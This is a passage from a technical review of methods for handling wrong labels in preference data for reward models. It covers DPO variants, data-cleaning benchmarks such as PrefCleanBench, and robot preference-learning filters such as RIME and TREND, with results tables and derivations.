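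Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, but report seeing no sign of this with their instruction-tuned models. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem for RW-DPO, whose guarantee requires the initial DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. Random flips shouldn't change that direction in a symmetric setting, but flips that depend on a feature can, even if only a minority of labels are flipped, and RW-DPO then stays near the wrong answer.

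In their simulations, when label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, plain DPO's estimate was off by an angle of 0.591 on average. RW-DPO did best of all the methods but reduced this only to 0.566, whereas a fit to the correct labels was off by 0.153. Correcting labels with the model's help thus removed about 6% of the error that the flips had added.

RGPO avoids this loop because it scores the annotators before the model has learned anything. But it scores them by how much they agree with each other, so it would also mark down the fact-checker if most of the others preferred longer answers. A trusted set of pairs with known answers gives a check that doesn't depend on the model or the other annotators. If each annotator also labels 100 of these pairs, a reliability of 0.9 can be estimated to within about 6 percentage points.

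## Finding bad pairs: filtering, flipping and reweighting

RE-PO, FA-DPO and RW-DPO all modify the loss to adjust how much each label is trusted during training. A developer can instead repair the dataset and leave the loss alone. Repaired data works with any training algorithm, people can read the pairs that a filter rejects, and the filter can use judges that had no part in the training run. The developer needs a way to flag suspect pairs, and must then choose whether to remove them, flip their labels or reduce their weight.

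### Reward gaps from models trained on the same data

The easiest way to find suspect labels is to use the dataset itself. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each on the same pairs in a different random order. A pair's reward gap is the labeled winner's reward minus the labeled loser's, averaged over the ten models. A negative gap means that the models scored the labeled loser higher on average, even though they were all trained on that label. Averaging reduces the random variation between training runs, but it can't remove a mistake that runs through the whole dataset, because all ten models learned from the same labels.

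About a quarter of the training pairs had negative gaps. To check whether such labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps. They also trained a reward model on each tenth of the training data, ordered by gap. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made those pairs useful for training.

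On the full dataset, how the methods compare depends on which labels are treated as correct. Uncorrected training scored higher than flipping or smoothing on the original validation labels, but was less stable on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected model was fitting the errors. That is plausible, but a reader who trusts the original annotators more than GPT-4 could draw the opposite conclusion. When they used the reward models to train a chatbot, GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement on harmful prompts and a smaller one on ordinary requests for help.

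### Judges from outside the dataset

An outside model that never trained on a dataset can't have memorized its wrong labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested two ways to find bad pairs with outside models. In one, GPT-4o scores both answers from 1 to 10, and the pair is suspect if the labeled loser scores higher. In the other, six public reward models vote on each pair, and the filter flags it if at least four favor the labeled loser, or all six in a stricter version. Checking the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset with GPT-4o cost about $350, and the vote took less than six hours on four high-end GPUs.

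The benefit of filtering depends heavily on who judges the pairs and what information they have. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from a reward model trained on already filtered data and added new pairs. The average score on reward-model benchmarks rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people did. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidelines, search engines and other AI tools raised it by 3.2. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labeled improved the score by 0.9 points.

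### PerpCorrect: a perplexity test

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, use a small trusted set in place of a large outside judge. Their method, PerpCorrect, first trains a surrogate, a copy of the language model, with DPO on about 50 clean pairs. For every pair in the noisy dataset it then computes

$$D = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_l),$$

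where the log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token. A large positive $D$ means that the surrogate finds the labeled winner less natural than the labeled loser, which suggests a wrong label.

Before this training, the values of $D$ form a single hump around zero, with right and wrong labels mixed together. Afterwards they form two overlapping humps. Flipping a label changes the sign of $D$, so if the correct pairs center on $-a$, randomly flipped ones center on $+a$ with the same spread $s$. PerpCorrect fits two normal curves of this kind, along with the share of wrong labels $\varepsilon$, and flips every pair beyond the point where the curves cross:

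$$D^* = \frac{s^2}{2a}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At that point a label is equally likely to be right or wrong. PerpCorrect retrains the surrogate several times to separate the humps. Each time, it adds more of the pairs at the two extremes to the training data, flipping the labels that look wrong.

The table shows reward accuracy for Llama-2 7B on HH-Golden, the version of Anthropic's data with rewritten winners.

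| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 94.9% |

On OpenAssistant conversations, a harder dataset, a smaller model reached 68.5% accuracy with PerpCorrect when 40% of the labels were flipped, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 45.2% for rDPO. PerpCorrect depends on having enough clean pairs. With 10 instead of 50, its accuracy on HH-Golden at the same flip rate fell to 81.4%.

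These results support the case for leaving the loss unchanged. After PerpCorrect repaired the data in which 40% of the labels were flipped, rDPO did only slightly better than DPO (95.7%), and cDPO did worse (88.4%). But every test used random flips, for which the mirror-image assumption holds exactly. If evaluators err mostly on close calls or long answers, the wrong labels won't form a mirror image of the right ones, and the crossing point is no longer meaningful.

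### Two models that select each other's data

A model that filters its own training data tends to keep the pairs that fit its current mistakes, which reinforces those mistakes. To reduce this effect, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) proposes Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model picks the 70 to 80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. A mistake that only one model has made is then less likely to reinforce itself. At the start of each epoch, the method also sorts the data from largest to smallest fitted margin, so that both models learn the easy pairs first.

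The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, after training on Anthropic's data.

| Method | No added flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Sorting only, no filtering | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Two models filter for each other, no sorting | 75.1% | 72.3% |
| Both | 77.6% | 74.4% |

Exchanging selections clearly beats self-selection. Having two models doesn't fully explain this, since an ensemble of two separately trained models scored only 68.8% without added flips. But sorting the data without discarding any also produced most of the improvement. The full method gained more without added flips (11.1 points) than with 40% (9.9). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original data already contains unreliable labels. Some of the gain may also come from a better training schedule. The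 filter itself improved only modestly. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% under ordinary training.

### SelectiveRM: labels that don't fit their neighbors

SelectiveRM, introduced in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compares a label with the model's predictions on similar texts. It works on single answers with scores rather than on pairs. Matching labeled example $i$ to the model's prediction for example $j$ has the cost

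$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z$ is an embedding of the text, $r_i$ the recorded score and $\hat r_j$ the predicted one. A match is cheap only if the texts are similar and the scores agree. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match all the labels to predictions, which would force the model to accommodate the wrong labels as well. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which has to match only a share $\kappa$ of the total. An answer labeled "good" among similar answers that the model rates "bad" is expensive to match, so it tends to stay unmatched and has no effect on that training step.

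The best $\kappa$ is about one minus the share of wrong labels, so the developer again needs an estimate of the error rate. With injected errors, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. Partial matching without the text-similarity term achieved 0.065 and 0.109, so most of the gain came from leaving out badly fitting labels. The paper's guarantee bounds the true error only on the examples the method keeps, and is useful only if those examples are mostly correct. According to the paper, the method may also fail, as trimming does, if wrong labels imitate a systematic pattern.

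### Remove, flip or reduce the weight

The best treatment depends on what share $f$ of the flagged labels is really wrong. Suppose each pair contributes a small common signal plus a much larger amount of scatter. A right label adds one unit of signal and a wrong one subtracts a unit. Adding $M$ flagged pairs to $N$ correct ones gives a signal-to-scatter ratio proportional to

$$\frac{N + (1-2f)M}{\sqrt{N+M}}.$$

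If $M$ is small compared with $N$, keeping the flagged pairs raises this ratio only when $f$ is below 1/4. Flipping their labels changes the sign of $1-2f$, so it raises the ratio only when $f$ is above 3/4. When $f$ is between 1/4 and 3/4, removing the pairs gives the highest ratio of the three options.

This fits Wang and colleagues' findings. If GPT-4's labels are right, 84% of the labels with the lowest gaps are wrong, so flipping them makes sense, but about 46% of those with gaps near zero are wrong, so removing them is safer. PerpCorrect, by contrast, flips a label as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, which works well when the two humps barely overlap and few pairs lie near the crossing point.

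Many detectors are not accurate enough for flipping. When Luo and colleagues simulated flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, PLC-DPO detected nearly every flip, but only 30 to 37% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Reversing every flagged label would have created about two errors for each one corrected. With settings chosen for reversing labels, 98 to 99% of RW-DPO's reversals were right, though it found as few as 27% of the flips in some conditions. When Luo and colleagues chose the settings using validation data, RW-DPO mostly reduced weights, because reversing even a few correct labels did more harm than correcting a flipped one did good.

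Reducing the weight is the best treatment in theory. In the calculation above, the ideal weight for a flagged pair is $1-2f$, with the label reversed if this is negative, and it does at least as well as any of the three simple choices. Smoothing the label by $f$ has the same effect at a fitted margin of zero. In practice nobody knows $f$ for each pair, so the methods use substitutes. Liang and colleagues weight each pair by its estimated quality and hold the total weight constant. GAPO, from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), gives less weight to pairs with brittle margins, which shift a lot when the model's parameters change slightly. Flipped labels are more common among such pairs in the paper's tests, but the paper does not treat brittleness as a measure of label quality.

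Developers who flip labels often require strong evidence first. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes building trusted sets of 256 and 512 pairs, reversing a label only if three different language models all rejected it. Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide their filter, which discarded 14 million of 40 million pairs. Adding back discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised their best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

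### PrefCleanBench

Most of these methods were tested by the people who proposed them. Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions. They cleaned four public datasets, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferred answers that remained, and then trained it with DPO. A separate reward model scored the results.

Besides the judges described above, the benchmark includes a reward-gap ensemble and several heuristics. The difficulty heuristic divides an answer's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt, so a low score means that the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict. It flags the pairs in which the labeled winner's score is lowest relative to the labeled loser's. Two more filters look only at the prompts. They keep the 6,000 that are most complex or most diverse, judged by automatic topic tags. The table gives average rewards,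 and where it has two numbers, the first is for removing the flagged pairs and the second for flipping them. (It leaves out one weaker filter, based on the difficulty of the preferred answer alone.)

| Flagging method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
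| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

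Removing the pairs that a majority of the reward models rejected gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping improved on the uncleaned data only three times, once by a negligible amount.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to see why flipping fails. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to these prompts were usually generic or made up. Flipping the label still trains the model on one of two bad answers, while removing the pair gets rid of both. Some flagged pairs also had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

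On PKU-SafeRLHF, majority removal scored 8.48 and majority flipping 3.18, but this gap is weaker evidence against flipping than its size suggests. Removing only the pairs that all six models reject should be a milder version of majority removal, since the majority rejects those pairs too. Yet it scored 3.27, about half the reward without any cleaning. Something other than the choice between removing and flipping must have affected these scores, perhaps unstable training on this dataset. On the other three datasets, majority removal beat majority flipping by 0.28, 0.23 and 1.38.

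Yeh and Li's explanation for why a vote beats a single judge is also doubtful. They argue that when two answers are equally bad, GPT-4o keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee splits and so is more likely to remove it. But an evenly split committee keeps the pair, because removal takes at least four votes out of six. If each model voted at random, the committee would remove the pair only 34% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone. Voting more likely helps because it averages out the models' individual errors.

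The share of data removed had no consistent effect. Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs by reward gap and describe 20 to 30% as the best range. But on UltraFeedback, every removal lowered the average reward, and larger removals lowered it more. Across all four datasets, training on data filtered this way beat training on the uncleaned data in only 6 of 16 settings. On HelpSteer2, the reward was 5.66 after removing 10% and 6.53 after removing 20%, a jump that is hard to attribute to label quality. Differences of a few tenths in the main table may therefore be due to chance.

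It is easy to read too much into the benchmark's other measure, the win-tie rate. This is the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o rates the model trained on cleaned data at least as highly as the one trained on uncleaned data. Ties count for both models, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, but only three raised the average reward.

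### Other algorithms and models

Majority removal worked well across training algorithms. Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven alternatives to DPO, including IPO, SLiC and rDPO. With the DPO results included, the average reward rose in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where it dropped from 6.92 to 4.31, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF. KTO learns from answers rated individually as good or bad.

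Cleaning the data also helped more than using a robust loss, rDPO. Without cleaning, rDPO scored lower than plain DPO on every dataset. Majority removal raised rDPO's score on all four, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on Anthropic-HH, but rDPO still scored below plain DPO trained on the uncleaned data.

The gains depended more on the dataset than on the model. With four other base models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, majority removal raised the reward in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, often by more than a point. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only three of eight cases, each time by a small amount. The first two datasets include many prompts that invite harmful answers, so cleaning may help most where labelers have to weigh helpfulness against harm.

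### Does the gain come from removing errors?

The two prompt filters don't use the answers or the label, so they can't identify wrong labels. Even so, keeping diverse prompts raised the reward by 0.77 on Anthropic-HH and 0.86 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 1.29 and 2.16 for majority removal. Across the eight training algorithms, keeping complex prompts beat the uncleaned data in 25 of 32 cases and majority removal in 12.

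Filtering by prompt may help because good prompts are more useful for training, or because they tend to come with better labels, as the HelpSteer2 examples suggest. But the filters also shorten training. On Anthropic-HH they keep less than 4% of the data, so one pass at the stated batch size of 64 takes about 94 steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full dataset. If 94 steps on selected prompts give a better model than 2,500 steps on everything, the uncleaned model may be worse partly because it was trained for too long. Cleaning also changes which answers the model imitates before DPO begins, so even when removing bad labels improves the model, better comparisons may not be the reason.

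None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random. A random filter that kept the same number of pairs as the majority vote would show how much of the gain comes from having less data. A run that cleaned only the DPO data would separate the effect on comparisons from the effect on imitation. Without these controls, the benchmark supports majority removal as a practical recipe but doesn't establish that it works by removing wrong labels. Yeh and Li note that, without known correct labels, they can't measure how many errors a filter finds or how many good labels it discards.

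### When similar models clean and score

Filtering with reward models removes pairs whose labels disagree with those models' scores. If the model used for evaluation scores answers similarly, the evaluation score will rise whether or not the removed labels were wrong. For example, a committee of reward models that scores long answers too highly would discard pairs in which a short answer won. Training on the remaining pairs would produce longer answers, and an evaluation model with the same bias would score them higher.

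Three of the six voters in PrefCleanBench are built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so if they agree, only one more vote is needed for a majority. Yeh and Li chose the voters from the RewardBench leaderboard, where, according to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models share a base model or have very similar training data. The scoring model was not one of the voters, but it may still not be independent of them.

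Yeh and Li rescored the results with two other reward models. Majority removal beat the uncleaned data in seven of eight comparisons; the exception was UltraFeedback under one of the scorers. That scorer comes from the same family as one of the voters, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Human judgments on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, which is reassuring, but the check covered only one dataset and one cleaning method.

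However, a method can score poorly even when the same model cleans its data and judges its results. GPT-4o did both for one method, with the same instructions. After it removed the pairs whose labels differed from its own choices, the trained models had win-tie rates of only 49% on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2, even though ties counted in their favor.

Tasks with checkable answers are a better test because they depend less on a judge's taste. When Liu and colleagues added flipped pairs to their training data, their reward model's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.2% on a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers, and from 80.0% to 83.4% on another of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code. Their filter relied on human labels, and no comparable test exists for the six-model vote.

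## Filtering labels from fallible teachers in robot control

The filters described so far start from a finished set of comparisons. When a simulated robot learns from preferences, the comparisons arrive during training, and what the robot has learned so far affects which ones come next. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, describe the usual loop:

1. The robot acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that chooses its movements, to earn more of the learned reward.
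2. The program cuts short clips from the recordings, typically 25 or 50 time steps long, and a teacher picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the labels so far with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps.
4. The robot goes back to acting, now with the updated reward.

Most later work builds on PEBBLE, a 2021 version of this loop with two additions. Before the first comparison, the robot explores by seeking unfamiliar states, so that the teacher has varied behavior to compare. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all of the robot's past behavior.

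### Why errors do more damage here

Labels are scarce in robot control. A walking robot typically learns from 500 to 2,000 of them, collected in sessions of 50 to 200, while Anthropic's dialogue dataset has 160,800 training pairs. With so few labels, random errors are less likely to average out.

When a robot keeps learning between labeling sessions, wrong labels can also affect which clips the teacher compares later. In a fixed dataset, a wrong label distorts the fit but doesn't change the other pairs. For example, a few early mistakes might lead a walking robot's reward model to give high reward for lying still. The robot then learns to lie still, the recordings fill up with clips of it on the ground, and the next session compares one way of lying down with another. The teacher can correct this by rejecting the bad behavior in later comparisons, but only if those labels are right and the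 clips still include something better.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, calculate how much errors in the learned reward can affect the policy. The learning algorithm scores each action by the expected total of later rewards, usually weighting each step's reward 0.99 times as much as the one before. If the learned reward is off by $\delta$ per step on average, the total can be off by $\delta + 0.99\,\delta + 0.99^2\delta + \dots = 100\,\delta$. This is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

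Most programs train three reward models and ask the teacher about the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most. Lee and colleagues found that this works better than choosing pairs at random, but it also produced more pairs that the teacher considered tied. A teacher who errs on close calls will therefore err more often on these pairs than on random ones.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Testing with people is slow, and nobody can look up their true reward. B-Pref therefore uses simulated teachers, which know the true reward $r$ and depart from perfect judgment in controlled ways. For two clips of $H$ steps, the teacher prefers A with probability

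$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t^A - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t^B\right]\right).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher picks the better clip, and $\gamma$ sets how much the early part of a clip counts. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in one way.

| Teacher | Behavior | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
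| Stochastic | Follows Bradley–Terry | $\beta = 1$ |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect label at random | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both totals are below $\delta$ | $\delta$ grows with the robot's skill |
| Tie-giving | Gives a half-and-half label if the totals differ by less than $\delta$ | $\delta$ grows with the robot's skill |

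For the last two teachers, the threshold $\delta$ is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If a robot gets a total reward of 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, $\delta$ is 3 for a 50-step clip. For the short-sighted teacher, the last ten steps of such a clip carry about 65% of the weight. This causes a systematic error because it always favors clips that end well.

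*Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains that the stochastic teacher's labels are noisy only on close comparisons, while the mistaken teacher can mislabel any comparison, easy or hard.

### How learners did with each teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They divided each robot's score by the score of a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most cases. Both learners did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving teachers, but often poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones.

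On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, skipped queries and ties were more useful than perfect labels. This may be because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are nearly the same, and training then pushes their rewards apart.

The stochastic teacher does harm even though its labels follow exactly the model that the learner assumes, because the labels are least reliable early in training, when errors can do the most damage. On the walking tasks a step earns at most 1, so two clips of a clumsy robot might total 2 and 3, and the teacher picks the better one only 73% of the time. Once the robot walks well, the totals can differ by 10 or more, and the teacher is almost always right.

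Label smoothing, which doesn't correct flipped labels, barely helped with the mistaken teacher. Lee and colleagues replaced each label with a 95–5 split between the two options. They cited Christiano and colleagues for the idea, but that team had used the mixture likelihood.

Researchers still use these teachers. For example, Kim and Choi (*To Go Far, Go Together*, 2026) use B-Pref's noise to test a method for training robots to suit many different users.

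### RIME: trust, set aside or reverse

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. Each time it refits the reward model, RIME sorts all the labels collected so far into three groups. It trains on the labels it classifies as reliable, ignores the doubtful ones, and reverses the ones it classifies as almost certainly wrong. A label that RIME ignores in one refit can return in a later one.

RIME sorts labels by the KL divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. When a label names one winner, this divergence equals the ordinary loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$. RIME therefore sorts pairs by their fitted margin, as most of the other filters do, and its contribution is how it sets the cutoffs.

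The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. If someone reverses one of those labels, the model gives the reversed version a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

$$-\ln\big(1-e^{-\rho}\big) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, correct labels have losses up to 0.1 and wrong ones have losses of at least 2.35, so any cutoff in between separates them. With $\rho = 1$, wrong labels can have losses as low as 0.46, so the two ranges overlap. Separation is guaranteed only when $\rho$ is below 0.69, which means the model already ranks every correctly labeled pair correctly.

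In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a tolerance:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + b_t\, s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. When the robot starts doing something new, correct labels can have high losses because the model has not been trained on such clips. The losses then spread out, which raises the threshold. The multiplier $b_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 0.4$, for example, RIME would at first accept any label that the model gives a probability of at least 12%, and later only those given at least 26%.

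The threshold settled at a loss of 0.97 on a walking task and 0.71 on a button-pressing task. The reward model gives labels with these losses probabilities of 38% and 49%. A simple calculation shows why the threshold settles there. If the largest trusted loss equals the threshold and the losses hardly vary, the threshold must satisfy $\tau = -\ln\tau + \tau/2$, which gives 0.70. This is close to 0.69, the loss of a label to which the model gives a probability of exactly 50%. So late in training, RIME keeps roughly the labels that the reward model already agrees with.

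RIME reverses a label when its loss exceeds a fixed upper threshold of $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, which means the model gives the label a probability below 0.1%. If the model is well calibrated and 10% of labels are flipped, fewer than 1% of these reversals are mistakes. But a model that has learned a bad shortcut can give correct labels equally low probabilities, and RIME then reverses them too.

### The warm start

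A filter that relies on the reward model is least reliable at the start, when that model is untrained. At this point PEBBLE keeps the policy from its exploration phase but discards the network that estimates future reward, and its new reward model is random. Its performance then drops sharply, and noisy labels make the drop worse.

RIME instead trains the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration reward, which is higher for states far from those the robot has visited. Cheng and colleagues rescale this reward to between −1 and 1, the range of the reward model's output. The policy, the reward model and the network that estimates future reward carry over into the main phase.

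The warm-started model reflects how unusual a state is, which is different from how good it is. Warm-starting probably helps a walking robot because moving around leads to more unusual states than lying on the floor.

### How well RIME works

The main experiments used three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a teacher that gave wrong labels at five error rates up to 30%. The table gives averages over all five rates, with ten runs each. Locomotion scores are returns, with a maximum of 1,000, and robot-arm scores are success rates. SURF, RUNE and MRN are extensions of PEBBLE designed to need fewer labels.

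| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| MRN | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43% | 15% | 6% |
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |

RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on four tasks and tied with it on Cheetah. It also led on Hammer, but results there varied widely. The methods designed to need fewer labels all did worse than plain PEBBLE, probably because they learn more from each label, including the wrong ones.

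These averages understate the harm done by errors, because Cheng and colleagues used twice as many labels once the error rate reached 20%, and four times as many for Hammer at 30%. In a separate test they kept the number of labels fixed:

| Task | Labels | 10% errors: PEBBLE / RIME | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749 / 909 | 490 / 806 | 230 / 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292 / 484 | 171 / 400 | 125 / 117 |
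| Button Press | 10,000 | 93% / 100% | 22% / 92% | 18% / 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% / 47% | 20% / 41% | 16% / 2% |

PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press fell sharply when the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 20%, while RIME's fell sharply between 20% and 30%. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer, though the Hammer result is uncertain because there were only five runs. At the same error rate, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's score on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%. PEBBLE's score on Walker rose from 230 to 431, but its success rate on Button Press rose by only 4 percentage points.

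### Which parts of RIME matter

Cheng and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with other remedies for wrong labels added, and RIME with its parts removed one at a time. The table shows the results of both tests, which used the larger number of labels and a 30% error rate.

| Method | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 28% |
| With a truncated logistic loss | 548 | 36% |
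| With the sigmoid loss | 453 | 71% |
| Dropping the highest-loss labels | 572 | 74% |
| RIME, warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| RIME, both thresholds but no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| RIME without the lower threshold | 492 | 35% |
| RIME without reversing labels | 693 | 51% |
| Full RIME | 741 | 80% |

On Walker, RIME's warm start alone adds about 50 points and its thresholds alone add about 25, but together they add 310. This fits the idea that the filter needs a reasonable reward model to begin with.

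Dropping the labels with the highest losses did surprisingly well. This method gradually raises the share it drops to 30%, which was exactly the error rate in these tests. It beat RIME's thresholds on both tasks when RIME had no warm start, although results varied a lot between runs. Compared with full RIME, which includes the warm start, it scored nearly as well on Quadruped (295 against 301) but much worse on Hammer (38% against 59%). It was not tested with a warm start, so it isn't clear how much of RIME's lead comes from its more elaborate thresholds.

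Letting the threshold change seems to matter. With a fixed threshold, the best of five values gave 468 on Walker and 65% on Button Press. The strictest value, 0.5, gave only 98 on Walker. A threshold that strict excludes every pair for which the model does not yet predict a preference.

### How far the evidence for RIME goes

These experiments show that RIME withstands uniform mistakes by a scripted teacher. Apart from the flipped labels, that teacher is perfect, so any label that contradicts the true reward is wrong, and there are no sincere minority preferences for a filter to discard. RIME also did well with the short-sighted and tie-giving teachers, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test it with the stochastic teacher, the other harmful one in B-Pref, whose apparent mistakes mostly occur when the two options are nearly equal.

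RIME beat PEBBLE in a small test with five students whose labels were wrong nearly 40% of the time. But in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that methods with no filter often beat RIME when errors depend on the clips.

Cheng and colleagues name three limitations: RIME needs more labels as the error rate rises, it adds several settings that need tuning, and B-Pref's teachers may not err the way people do. They also report that RIME breaks down at an error rate of 40% on Cheetah and 45% on Walker, and that ten times as many labels didn't fix this. That isn't surprising, since by the voting calculation, error rates of 40 to 45% require 25 to 100 times as many labels. Some human data has even more errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 55% and 60% of the labels in two robot-hand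 datasets contradict the true reward.

### TREND: three reward models and a few demonstrations

RIME's three reward models act as one filter, so they can reinforce a mistake they share. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) has its three models select data for each other, much as Collaborative Reward Modeling does with two models for language data. In each batch, the first model picks the 60% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the second model trains on them. The second picks for the third, and the third for the first. The models start with different weights and see the data in different orders, which keeps them from becoming too similar.

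TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of the task. The robot first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. During the main phase, the share of each training batch that comes from the demonstrations falls from half to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps.

With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks, using one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. Given the same demonstrations, PEBBLE and RIME averaged about half of TREND's success rate or less. The comparison may be a little unfair to RIME, because if imitation replaced its exploration phase too, RIME lost the reward that its warm start learns from.

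On Button Press with 40% of the labels wrong, plain PEBBLE failed completely. Having the models teach each other raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the filter prevented total failure but didn't give good results.

On Hammer with 40% errors, the filter raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. Out of every 100 labels, it kept 60, of which about 48 were right and 12 wrong. If the remaining errors behaved like random flips, those 60 labels would be about five times as useful as the original 100. TREND always kept 60% of the labels, which happened to be exactly the share that were correct at this error rate. A version in which each model selected its own data did worse than TREND but better than PEBBLE.

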